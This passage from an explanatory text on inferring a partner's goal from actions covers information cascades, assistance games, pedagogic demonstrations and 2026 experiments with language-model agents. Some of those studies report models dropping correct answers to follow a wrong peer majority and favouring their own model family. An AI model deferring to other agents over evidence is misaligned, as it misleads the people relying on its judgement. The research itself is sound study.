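In the simple model, part of the trouble is that a cook who is 51% sure of soup makes the same soup as one who is 99% sure. Eyster and Rabin remove this limitation by letting each person's action show exactly how sure they are, and by allowing clues of any strength. Correct reasoners then always reach the truth in the end. Each takes the last person's belief, which already includes every earlier clue, and adds one more. Naive people add up the beliefs of everyone before them. If $s_\tau$ is how sure person $\tau$'s own clue would make someone with no other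 information, and $a_t$ is the belief that person $t$ arrives at, then

$$\ln\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}=\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}+\sum_{\tau<t}2^{\,t-1-\tau}\,\ln\frac{s_\tau}{1-s_\tau}.$$

A correct reasoner would count every clue once. The third naive person counts the first clue twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. If the first few clues are misleading, even infinitely many accurate later ones may not outweigh them.

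In Eyster and Rabin's simulation, about 11% of naive groups became fully confident of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, correct reasoners were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer only 0.2% of the time. In any setting, someone who starts from even odds and reasons correctly will be 99% sure of a wrong answer at most about 1% of the time.

Eyster and Rabin also prove that if a naive group stays fairly sure for a long time without becoming certain, it is more likely to be wrong than right. This is because the group would have become certain if new clues had not kept contradicting its belief.

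Partners who keep watching each other can learn less well than they would alone. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and receive a new private clue every turn. Each would eventually learn the truth alone. If they are naive and watch one another, all three can settle on the wrong answer, so on average they would do better to ignore each other.

In all these models, everyone has the same preferences. Each cook wants to make the dish that the table ordered and knows that the others want this too, so the shared-intent assumption is true, but the group still fails. Strictly speaking, the goals are parallel, since each person is rewarded for their own choice. With a common payoff, the third cook would have some reason to make the dish she heard, because the cooks after her could learn from it. But the helper and her colleague could have a common payoff and still double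 count, since the helper's calculation doesn't use the payoff.

### Language models that watch each other's actions

Two experiments from 2026 put language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, in a similar position. The agents have parallel goals. None knows at first where the reward is, and each can watch what others do and earn.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of sixteen agents search a 101 × 101 grid for 15 rounds. Each point had a hidden payoff of up to 100. Every agent chose one point per round, tried to maximise its own total, and saw all earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The language-model agents all ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For comparison, the researchers built Bayesian agents, which fit a statistical model to the payoffs they have seen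 and use a fixed rule to balance trying new points against returning to good ones. The researchers also used data from a 2012 experiment in which people played the same game on different payoff landscapes.

An agent counted as copying if it chose a point within a distance of 3 of a neighbour's previous choice. The table shows the correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned. The last column gives the share of games in which any agent found a payoff of at least 99. This share varies with the difficulty of the landscape.

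| Agents | Copied | Correlation with payoff | Found the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random first move | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian agents | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| Humans | 54% | 0.69 | not comparable |

The Bayesian agents copied almost as often as the default language models and did far better, so frequent copying alone does not explain the language models' worse results. He et al. think that the language models copied their neighbours' locations without paying enough attention to the rewards there. The correlations fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they compare overall rates and do not show why an agent made any particular choice. An agent that stays where it is also counts as copying if its neighbour was there too.

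The language models' first move is easier to interpret. Of 7,680 first choices in the default condition, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid, so sixteen agents used a round to learn the payoff of a single point. He and colleagues then added an instruction to pick the first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, more than three times the largest effect of network shape. These agents copied even more than the default ones, but their neighbours had tried different points.

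*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) also accounted for the tokens (pieces of text) that agents use to watch each other. Ten agents played the same 25 slot machines for 100 rounds. Before each play, an agent could look at one other agent's last choice and payoff. Each agent had a fixed number of tokens per round for both thinking and acting, and earned nothing if it used them up before playing.

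A simple algorithm got 25.68 more reward over the 100 rounds when it could watch others than when it couldn't. It estimated each machine's payoff, added a bonus for machines it had tried less often, and used the same kind of rule to decide whether to watch someone and whom. None of the three language models clearly gained from access to others, which changed total reward by +1.5% for Qwen3-14B, +4.0% for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Their reward per token fell by 30%, 42% and 52%, respectively, though only the 52% drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

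When GPT-OSS agents copied a machine, it was better than the best one they had found themselves in 93.2% of comparable plays. But once they could see good machines, they crowded onto them, and the group tried far fewer of the others. Copying helped each agent but made the group less likely to discover something better. Qwen's agents thought for so long about whether to copy that they played in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when alone.

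In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues let groups of five agents write, revise and copy "skill files", written instructions for doing a task. Learning from these files is closer to copying a policy than to interpreting a trajectory. When token use was equal, neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly better with access to others. By the end, the five skills in use in a GPT-OSS group descended from a single early revision on average, compared with almost five when the agents worked alone. An observer might therefore mistake the group's similar skills for five independent successes.

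### Language models that see each other's answers

Other experiments measure how models respond to each other's stated answers. The models don't have to infer a goal from a partner's actions, so these experiments bear only indirectly on learning from trajectories, but they show how readily a model replaces its own answer with another's. The helper's colleague might do the same if he had heard a clue of his own.

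In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers had no group label, models dropped the answer they gave alone and took up the majority's in 13.3% of trials. Averaged over three kinds of group, this rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even when the labels were arbitrary, models assigned to "Group Blue" conformed 16.4% of the time to a blue majority and 4.2% of the time to a green one.

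Another kind of group was the model's family, meaning models from the same series. Models followed a wrong majority from their own family 16.4% of the time and one from another family 6.9% of the time. If models in one family tend to make the same mistakes, agreement within the family is weaker evidence than agreement between families, yet the models gave it more weight.

A dissenting peer did not reliably help either. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But in the models, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group identity. However, Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning also made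 models less likely to accept a majority that was right.

The number of peers each model can see also matters. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven models judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already assessed. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all now old. After each round, a formula combined each model's judgement with its neighbours', weighted by each model's stated confidence. When a model's own view had a weight of 0.75, GPT-4o groups were right 79% of the time if each model saw two others and 85% if each saw all six. The groups in which each model saw all six also agreed sooner, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. A single GPT-4o was right 70% of the time.

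Seeing more peers did not make these groups worse on average, but Han and colleagues report standard errors of just under 9 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Well-connected groups with little self-reliance also made more of their mistakes with high confidence. The formula pushed the agents towards agreement, so the speed of consensus is weak evidence of how far the models would have conformed without it.

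*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a more extreme result from agents that assess applications in sequence. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The paper attributes this to cascades, but similar models reading the same application would often agree without influencing each other. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) provides more direct evidence of influence, finding that majority pressure suppresses agents' own corrections during a debate.

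Copying can damage a group's judgement even when no individual gets worse. *PACE* (2026) proves this for agents that repeatedly either keep their answer or copy a randomly chosen other agent. Average accuracy stays the same, but the answers become more alike until everyone agrees. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. After enough copying, all five agree, and their shared answer is right only 70% of the time.

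### Keeping a partner's evidence separate

Partners can avoid some of this by exploring privately before they watch each other. The best evidence that this helps is the random first move used by He and colleagues. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting independent judgements before agents see their peers, but did not test this. Later exploration seems to help less. Jha and colleagues barred their slot-machine players from watching others in 15% of rounds and made them try a new machine instead. GPT-OSS agents tried more machines, but agents that could watch others still did not reliably beat agents that could not.

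It may also help to wait until peers have found something before observing them. Jha and colleagues gave each skill-writing agent four chances to look at a peer, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. Peers had more time to improve their skills before the later observations. GLM finished 2.42 percentage points higher when its observations were spread out than when they all came early. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant.

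Another remedy is to copy only when it helps, as the slot-machine algorithm did. The rule for when to copy may not need to be complex. In the skill-writing experiment, a controller that chose at random between revising and copying used over 75% fewer tokens than a system that only revised, and its final accuracy was within about one percentage point. Part of the saving came from not having to test copied skills. A controller that learned which peers to copy showed no clear advantage over the random one. The helper, however, can't see the payoffs of her colleague's choices, so she can't use a rule based on them.

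But she can discount his agreement. Suppose she is 70% sure of soup and thinks it equally likely that her colleague is copying her or following a 70% clue of his own. If the order is soup, he will make soup with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$. If it is salad, he will make soup with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$. Seeing him make soup should raise her confidence only to 75%, instead of 84%. If he makes salad, he can't be copying her, so his clue counts in full and brings her confidence back down to 50%.

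With many partners, she can use the effective number of independent ones. *PACE* gives this as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

where $K$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. At a correlation of 0.5, seven agents are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit on what adding agents can achieve and argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers.

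Discounting stops the helper from becoming too sure, but it can't recover a clue that her colleague ignored when he copied her. To recover it, they have to share what they know as well as watch each other. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades can lock in the wrong choice because people see only actions, while a group that also sees everyone's clues keeps learning. The helper could ask her colleague whether he heard the order himself or started on the onions because he saw her with the pot.

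## Doing the task and showing the task

The fourth premise is that the learner has the right model of why the partner chose its actions. So far, the colleague has cooked as though nobody were watching. If he notices the helper and realises that she missed the order, he may fetch the soup pot ten minutes before he needs it and leave it where she can see it. A helper who uses the noisily rational model will treat fetching the pot early as a slip, although he did it for her benefit.

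An *expert demonstration* is behaviour that earns the most immediate reward, regardless of what an observer learns from it. In an *instructive demonstration*, the demonstrator gives up some immediate reward to show the observer more about the goal. For example, fetching the pot early slows the colleague slightly but shows the observer that the goal isn't salad.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

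In the common-payoff game described earlier, only the human knows the goal $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this game *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), and later researchers often call it an assistance game. The starting state and the goal are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. At every step, both players see the current state and each other's actions.

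Standard IRL fixes the human's behaviour in advance by assuming that the human acts as an expert would. In a CIRL game, the human chooses a policy, as the robot does, and can choose one that teaches. Teaching and learning earn no reward in themselves, so either is worthwhile only if it raises the reward that the players share.

In most games with private information, each player has to track everything it has seen and guess what the other has seen. CIRL is simpler, because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

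To see why, imagine a coordinator that doesn't know $\theta$. At every step, it tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "if the order is soup, fetch the pot; if it is salad, wash lettuce". It then sees what the human does and updates its probabilities for $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator is therefore a single agent that can't see part of the state, and such an agent can act optimally on its current probabilities without remembering how it reached them. In the earlier example, the helper was 88% sure of salad after two lettuces, and also after three lettuces and some butter. If the kitchen is otherwise in the same state, she should do the same thing in both cases.

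However, the coordinator knows the human's rule because it wrote the rule. The helper has to guess her colleague's rule, and a wrong guess will give her a wrong belief about the dish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their optimal pair is what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the same paper shows why the human might depart from expert behaviour. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$, where the first number is paperclips and the second is staples. The robot sees this and then makes $(0,90)$, $(50,50)$ or $(90,0)$. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over it between 0 and 1.

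An expert considers only the value of the two items. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, two paperclips are worth $2\theta$, and one of each is worth 1. The expert therefore makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. One of each is never the single best choice, and it ties with the other two options only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

If a robot that expects an expert sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The robot gets no more evidence before it acts, and the reward is linear in $\theta$, so it does best by acting as if $\theta$ equalled this mean. Ninety staples are then worth $90 \times 0.75 = 67.5$, compared with 50 for the even split, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta = 0.5$ and makes 50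 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

A human who knows how the robot will respond should compare the totals for both players.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward | Total at $\theta = 0.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | $92(1-\theta)$ | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | $51$ | 51.00 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | $92\theta$ | 45.08 |

At $\theta = 0.49$, the expert's choice of two staples is worth 1.02 on the human's turn, 0.02 more than making one of each. But if the human makes one of each, the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

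One of each beats two staples when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, which means when $\theta > 41/92$. It beats two paperclips when $51 > 92\theta$, or $\theta < 51/92$. So the human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies in

$$\left[\tfrac{41}{92},\, \tfrac{51}{92}\right] \approx [0.446,\ 0.554],$$

whereas an expert would do so only at a single point. At either end of the interval, the human gives up about 0.11 and the robot gains about 0.11, so the human is indifferent.

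This example proves a theorem. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathbf{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. Then there are games in which

$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E .$$

Even when the robot expects the human to behave like an expert and responds as well as it can, the human may do better by behaving differently.

The human departs from the expert's policy because they share a payoff with the learner. The person running to the shelter in the park and the visitor watching have only parallel goals, so the runner has no reason to take a slower route that would make the destination clearer. When the first premise holds in its strong form, as a common payoff, a partner who knows it is being watched has a reason to depart from the expert behavior that standard IRL assumes.

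The theorem shows that this reason exists, but not that it is strong. Only 11% of the possible values of $\theta$ fall in the interval. Averaged over all possible values of $\theta$, the instructive policy raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

The robot's mistaken model also does no harm here. After seeing one of each, the robot is certain that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, when it should believe only that $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. Fifty of each is the best choice throughout that range, so the robot still acts correctly. But its false certainty could cause a mistake in a later task. If $\theta$ were 0.45, a robot convinced that the two items were equally valuable would be willing to swap 100 staples for 100 paperclips, and would lose 10 in value.

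### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

The gain can be larger when there is more to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of features, and the robot must infer the weights. Each feature is strongest at a known point and fades with distance.

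An expert heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is and little else. This is a handicap for a robot that may start on the far side of the grid, near a second good area that it has never seen the human visit. To generate instructive demonstrations, the researchers chose the trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

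The first term is the reward the trajectory earns. In the second, $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average total the robot would expect if the weights were $\theta$. The robot's IRL method works by matching these totals, so a trajectory whose totals are close to $\phi_\theta$ leads it towards the right weights. The constant $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to get closer to $\phi_\theta$. In the paper's illustration, the resulting path visits both good areas.

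The researchers compared the two policies on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features in one condition and 10 in another. They measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the two sets of rewards differed. The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features, which the researchers take to mean that 3 features are easier to teach.

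They also varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be. As with the values of $\beta$ earlier, a robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed nearly perfect behaviour could not distinguish sets of weights that lead to the same path. An assumption in between lost the least reward. The simulated human in this experiment adapted to the robot, so the best assumption was the one that made the robot easiest to teach, whether or not it described the human accurately.

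### How people show a task

Both players on the grid were programs, and a person might not go to this trouble. In experiments first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people do. Their model of a teacher starts from an observer who uses the ordinary Bayesian update from a noisily rational partner. The teacher then chooses a trajectory with probability

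$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \tau')^{\alpha}},$$

where $P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the observer would give the true goal after seeing $\tau$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. Ho and colleagues explain the idea with numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely random examples of "even numbers", but someone who sees the first will probably think that the concept is "the number 2".

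In the first experiment, sixty people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told half of them where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They paid the other half according to how well a partner who didn't know the location did after seeing their moves. Reaching a goal reveals which goal it is, but the people showing the task still tended to avoid paths that at first seemed to lead to a different goal. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, they took the clearer path 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

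In the second experiment, with another sixty people, there was more to teach. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose people 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. People doing the task went straight to the goal. People showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they went back to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task.

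The two groups won the same number of points, since detours over safe tiles didn't lose any. So the experiment shows that people make their behaviour more informative when this doesn't reduce their reward. It is weaker evidence that they would give up reward to do so, as the human with the paperclips does.

A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing demonstrations than from the others, although it is based on the assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The same demonstrations would be poor training data for behavioural cloning, because a clone of a person who stepped back and forth between orange and purple would learn to do the same.

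Human learners benefit further if they know they are being taught. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed people recordings of someone either doing or showing a task, and told them either that the behaviour was meant to communicate or that it wasn't. People learned more when the demonstrator had meant to teach, and also when they believed the demonstrator had meant to.

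*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) compares this with language. If a friend says they ate "some of the pizza", the words are literally true even if none is left, but you infer that some remains because a helpful friend would otherwise have said "all". Similarly, a father who ties a shoe slowly in front of his daughter wants both to tie it and to teach her how. She can tell from his pauses and exaggerations which movements matter, as long as she realises that he is exaggerating for her.

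### The case for reading actions as lessons

A learner can therefore interpret the same trajectory in two ways. A *literal* learner assumes the partner was only doing the task. A *pedagogic* learner, which some papers call pragmatic, assumes the partner chose its actions partly to influence what a literal learner would conclude from them.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) shows what the pedagogic reading can add, using a simulated kitchen where the dish is either soup or salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The robot begins by believing that the human wants salad, but she wants soup. At her second turn, she waits. A literal robot doesn't learn enough from this and fails to make the soup. A pedagogic robot sees the same actions but concludes that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad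 and knew the robot was watching for clues would have added the spinach.

The researchers calculated how often two human-robot pairs would cook the right dish when there were four recipes. In one pair, the human acted as an expert and the robot used standard IRL. In the other, the human considered what the robot would learn, and the robot took this into account.

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pedagogic robot |
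|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A moderately careful human who teaches does about as well as a perfect human who doesn't teach. But the table's two columns differ in both the human and the robot, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from how the robot interprets the human's actions. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the pedagogic robot expected, and a real cook probably wouldn't.

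### What happens when the learner picks the wrong reading

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park and infers whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

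Suppose the robot sees the person on the pavement, having started from even odds. On the literal reading, the probability that grass is allowed falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If we assume the person was teaching, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. This conclusion is much too strong if the person was not teaching.

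To compare the outcomes, suppose the robot has three options. It can treat the grass as allowed or as forbidden, and either choice scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. It can also stop and ask, which scores 0.8 whether or not the grass is allowed. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pedagogic robot treats the grass as forbidden. After seeing the person on the grass, both robots treat it as allowed. The average scores are as follows.

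| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs rank in the same order in every common-payoff game, although some may tie. Two pedagogic players do best, followed by a pedagogic human with a literal robot, two literal players, and a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

The proof compares each human-robot pair with the next one down in the ranking. With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is by definition the best response to that human. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human because teaching would otherwise be pointless. With a literal human, the literal robot is the best response, so it does at least as well as the pedagogic one. So a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for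 a lesson never does better than one that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour.

This makes the literal reading the safer choice in the worst case, but it doesn't always do better on average. The two mistakes in the ranking involve different humans. A learner can't choose its human, but it can compare how much each reading gains or loses with the same human. In the park, the pedagogic reading gains 0.10 if the person is teaching and loses 0.10 if not, so it does better on average whenever more than half of people teach. The theorem doesn't establish how these two amounts compare in other games.

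Evidence from real people is less favourable to the pedagogic reading. Milli and Dragan ran both robots on the human demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the rewards less accurately from people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts that it should do clearly better, as it did in simulations with model teachers.

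Part of the explanation is that not everyone the experimenters asked to teach did so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to show it. When the researchers simulated teachers with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

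Ho and colleagues point out that an observer can be unsure whether someone is trying to communicate and can infer this along with everything else. If the robot in the park thinks that 70% of people teach, then seeing a person on the pavement should leave it 13% sure that grass is allowed, compared with 33% under the literal reading and zero under the pedagogic one. On the coloured tiles, however, giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model did not make its inferences more accurate, even though that model predicted people's moves far better than either pure one.

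Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse for inferring goals. In kitchen terms, suppose a cook makes soup on three nights and salad on six. He starts the soup twice with stock and once with onions, and the salad four times with lettuce and twice with onions. One model gets these frequencies exactly right, while another wrongly predicts that he starts with onions on two-thirds of salad nights. Only onions leave the dish in doubt. If both dishes are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, then after seeing onions the accurate model gives salad a 50% chance and the inaccurate one gives it 67%. The inaccurate model's figure matches the record, since two of the three onion nights were salad nights.

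The inaccurate model does better here because its error happens to offset a wrong prior. The prior was even, but there were twice as many salad nights as soup nights. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give salad a probability of 67%. This is a reason to check the whole inference against known goals, not only the model of the partner's behaviour.

The human learners who benefited from being told they were watching a lesson did not have this trouble. Their idea of how people teach may have been more accurate than the robot's model. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing instead on making robots that are simple enough for people to teach well.

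### When a literal learner cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal learner can leave its partner with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot each place one more. One target needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

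Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side and so puts the first one there. This is the only correct move for that target, but it is also one of two correct moves for the other. If the robot began with probability $b$ on the human's target, the literal reading raises this only to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b},$$

however rational it takes the human to be. When $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not help either. That move fits only the other target, so the robot would put its block at the side and complete the same wrong shape. No available action gets the human the right shape.

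A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have started on top, because that move makes the goal clear. If the person places a block at the side, the robot therefore infers that both go at the side. A person who wants the other shape loses nothing by starting on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that makes it clear without any loss, one round of such reasoning lets the pair do as well as they could have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

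Milli and Dragan's ranking still applies to these blocks. If each correct block scores 1, each wrong one scores −1, and the robot starts with $b = 0.2$, the literal robot averages 1.6 whether or not the human teaches. The pedagogic robot averages 2 with a human who teaches and 1.2 with one who doesn't. But the literal robot fails everyone who wants the less expected shape, and they can do nothing about it, while someone the pedagogic robot misunderstands can get the right shape next time by placing the first block differently.

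This works only if the human notices very small differences. Starting on top helps because a robot left in doubt is slightly more likely to slip, but this benefit shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more reliable. When $b$ is below one third, the human's rationality has to grow exponentially with the robot's for the signal to remain clear. The proof assumes the limit in which both are perfectly rational, and the researchers tested the method only on the blocks.

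Even two perfect reasoners may need to agree on what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for an object of either color. Pressing blue for blue is the natural choice, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both players expect it. Each of these is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways for a team to coordinate, which works only if everyone follows it. In the kitchen, fetching a pot early might mean "we are making soup" or "please wash this", depending on the convention.

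*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a human and an assistant could develop such a code through repeated play, without agreeing on it beforehand. In each round the human learns a goal, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. The paper gives an efficient learning method for each player. Over many rounds, a pair using these methods is guaranteed to earn on average at least about 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed code would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The assistant can tell when it has misread a signal because it sees the reward after every round. Without that feedback, the helper might keep washing the pot whenever her colleague meant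 soup.

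## Learning the task while working beside the partner

A learner can understand a partner most easily if it watches for a while before acting. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), an agent walks around a small grid to one of four goals, and the learner can open a shortcut in a wall for a small penalty. Before deciding, the learner sees the first four steps of four walks that the agent took without help. The agent doesn't know that the learner exists, so it can't be responding to the learner or teaching it. The average return was −4.82 for a learner that had not watched, −4.66 for one that had, and −4.48 for one that knew the goal.

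In a busy kitchen, the helper has to start work at the same time as her colleague, and he reacts to what she does. The fourth premise requires her to have the right model of why he acts, so she also has to know how he takes her into account.

The Bayesian update needs only a small change. Let $h_k$ be the history at step $k$, meaning the current state and everything both agents have done so far, and let $a^P_k$ be what the partner does next. Then

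$$P(\theta \mid h_t) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{k<t} P(a^P_k \mid h_k, \theta).$$

The learner's own actions add no factors to the product because the learner chose them without knowing $\theta$, so they are equally likely under every goal. But they are part of $h_k$, so the learner has to compute the probability of the partner's action given what the learner had just done.

### Missing actions, early help and corrections

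Suppose a helper doesn't know whether her colleague is making soup or salad. The two are equally likely, and only soup needs bread. If he were making soup alone, he would have cut the bread by now with probability 0.8, so if the loaf is still whole, her belief in soup should fall to $0.2/1.2$, or 17%. But if she is standing next to the bread with nothing to do, he might leave it for her. If he does so three times out of four when making soup, the probability that he has cut it himself by now drops to 0.2, and the whole loaf lowers her belief in soup only to $0.8/1.8$, or 44%. If she uses the first calculation in the second situation, she will probably decide that nobody wants bread, while he waits for her to cut it.

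Helping too early can hide evidence of the partner's goal. Onion soup and onion tart both need sliced onions and grated cheese, but only the soup needs bread and only the tart needs pastry. A helper who doesn't know which dish her colleague is making might cut the bread and roll out the pastry to save him time. He then goes straight to the cheese, as he would for either dish, so she learns nothing about which one he is making. She would have done better to grate the cheese herself, since both dishes need it. He would then have reached the choice between bread and pastry sooner, and she would have seen which dish he was making.

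A wrong move can produce strong evidence about the task. Suppose the helper starts washing lettuce when the order is equally likely to be soup or salad. If it is soup, her colleague stops her with probability 0.9. If it is salad, he stops her with probability 0.1, perhaps because he wants a different lettuce. She can then be 90% sure that the order is soup if he stops her, or salad if he doesn't.

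But he may not be looking. If he notices what she is doing only half the time, he stops her on 45% of soup nights and 5% of salad nights. Being stopped still makes soup 90% likely, but being left alone now makes salad only 63% likely.

### Questions and answers between two trained agents

In Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting task, the principal, which is given the target, and the assistant both move from the first step, with no separate watching phase. In the basic version, a task lasts ten steps. Collecting an object of the right kind adds 1 to the agents' joint reward, and collecting one of the wrong kind subtracts 1.

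Both agents are neural networks with a memory. The researchers trained them together with Q-learning and then tested ten trained pairs on 100 new tasks. In a second version, they penalized the principal 0.4 for each move, which gave it a reason to leave the work to the assistant.

| Team | Joint reward, free movement | Joint reward, principal pays to move |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
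| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When the principal was penalized, the assistant's collecting accounted for 3.2 of the 3.6. In some of those tasks the principal stayed still, and the assistant inferred the target from its lack of movement.

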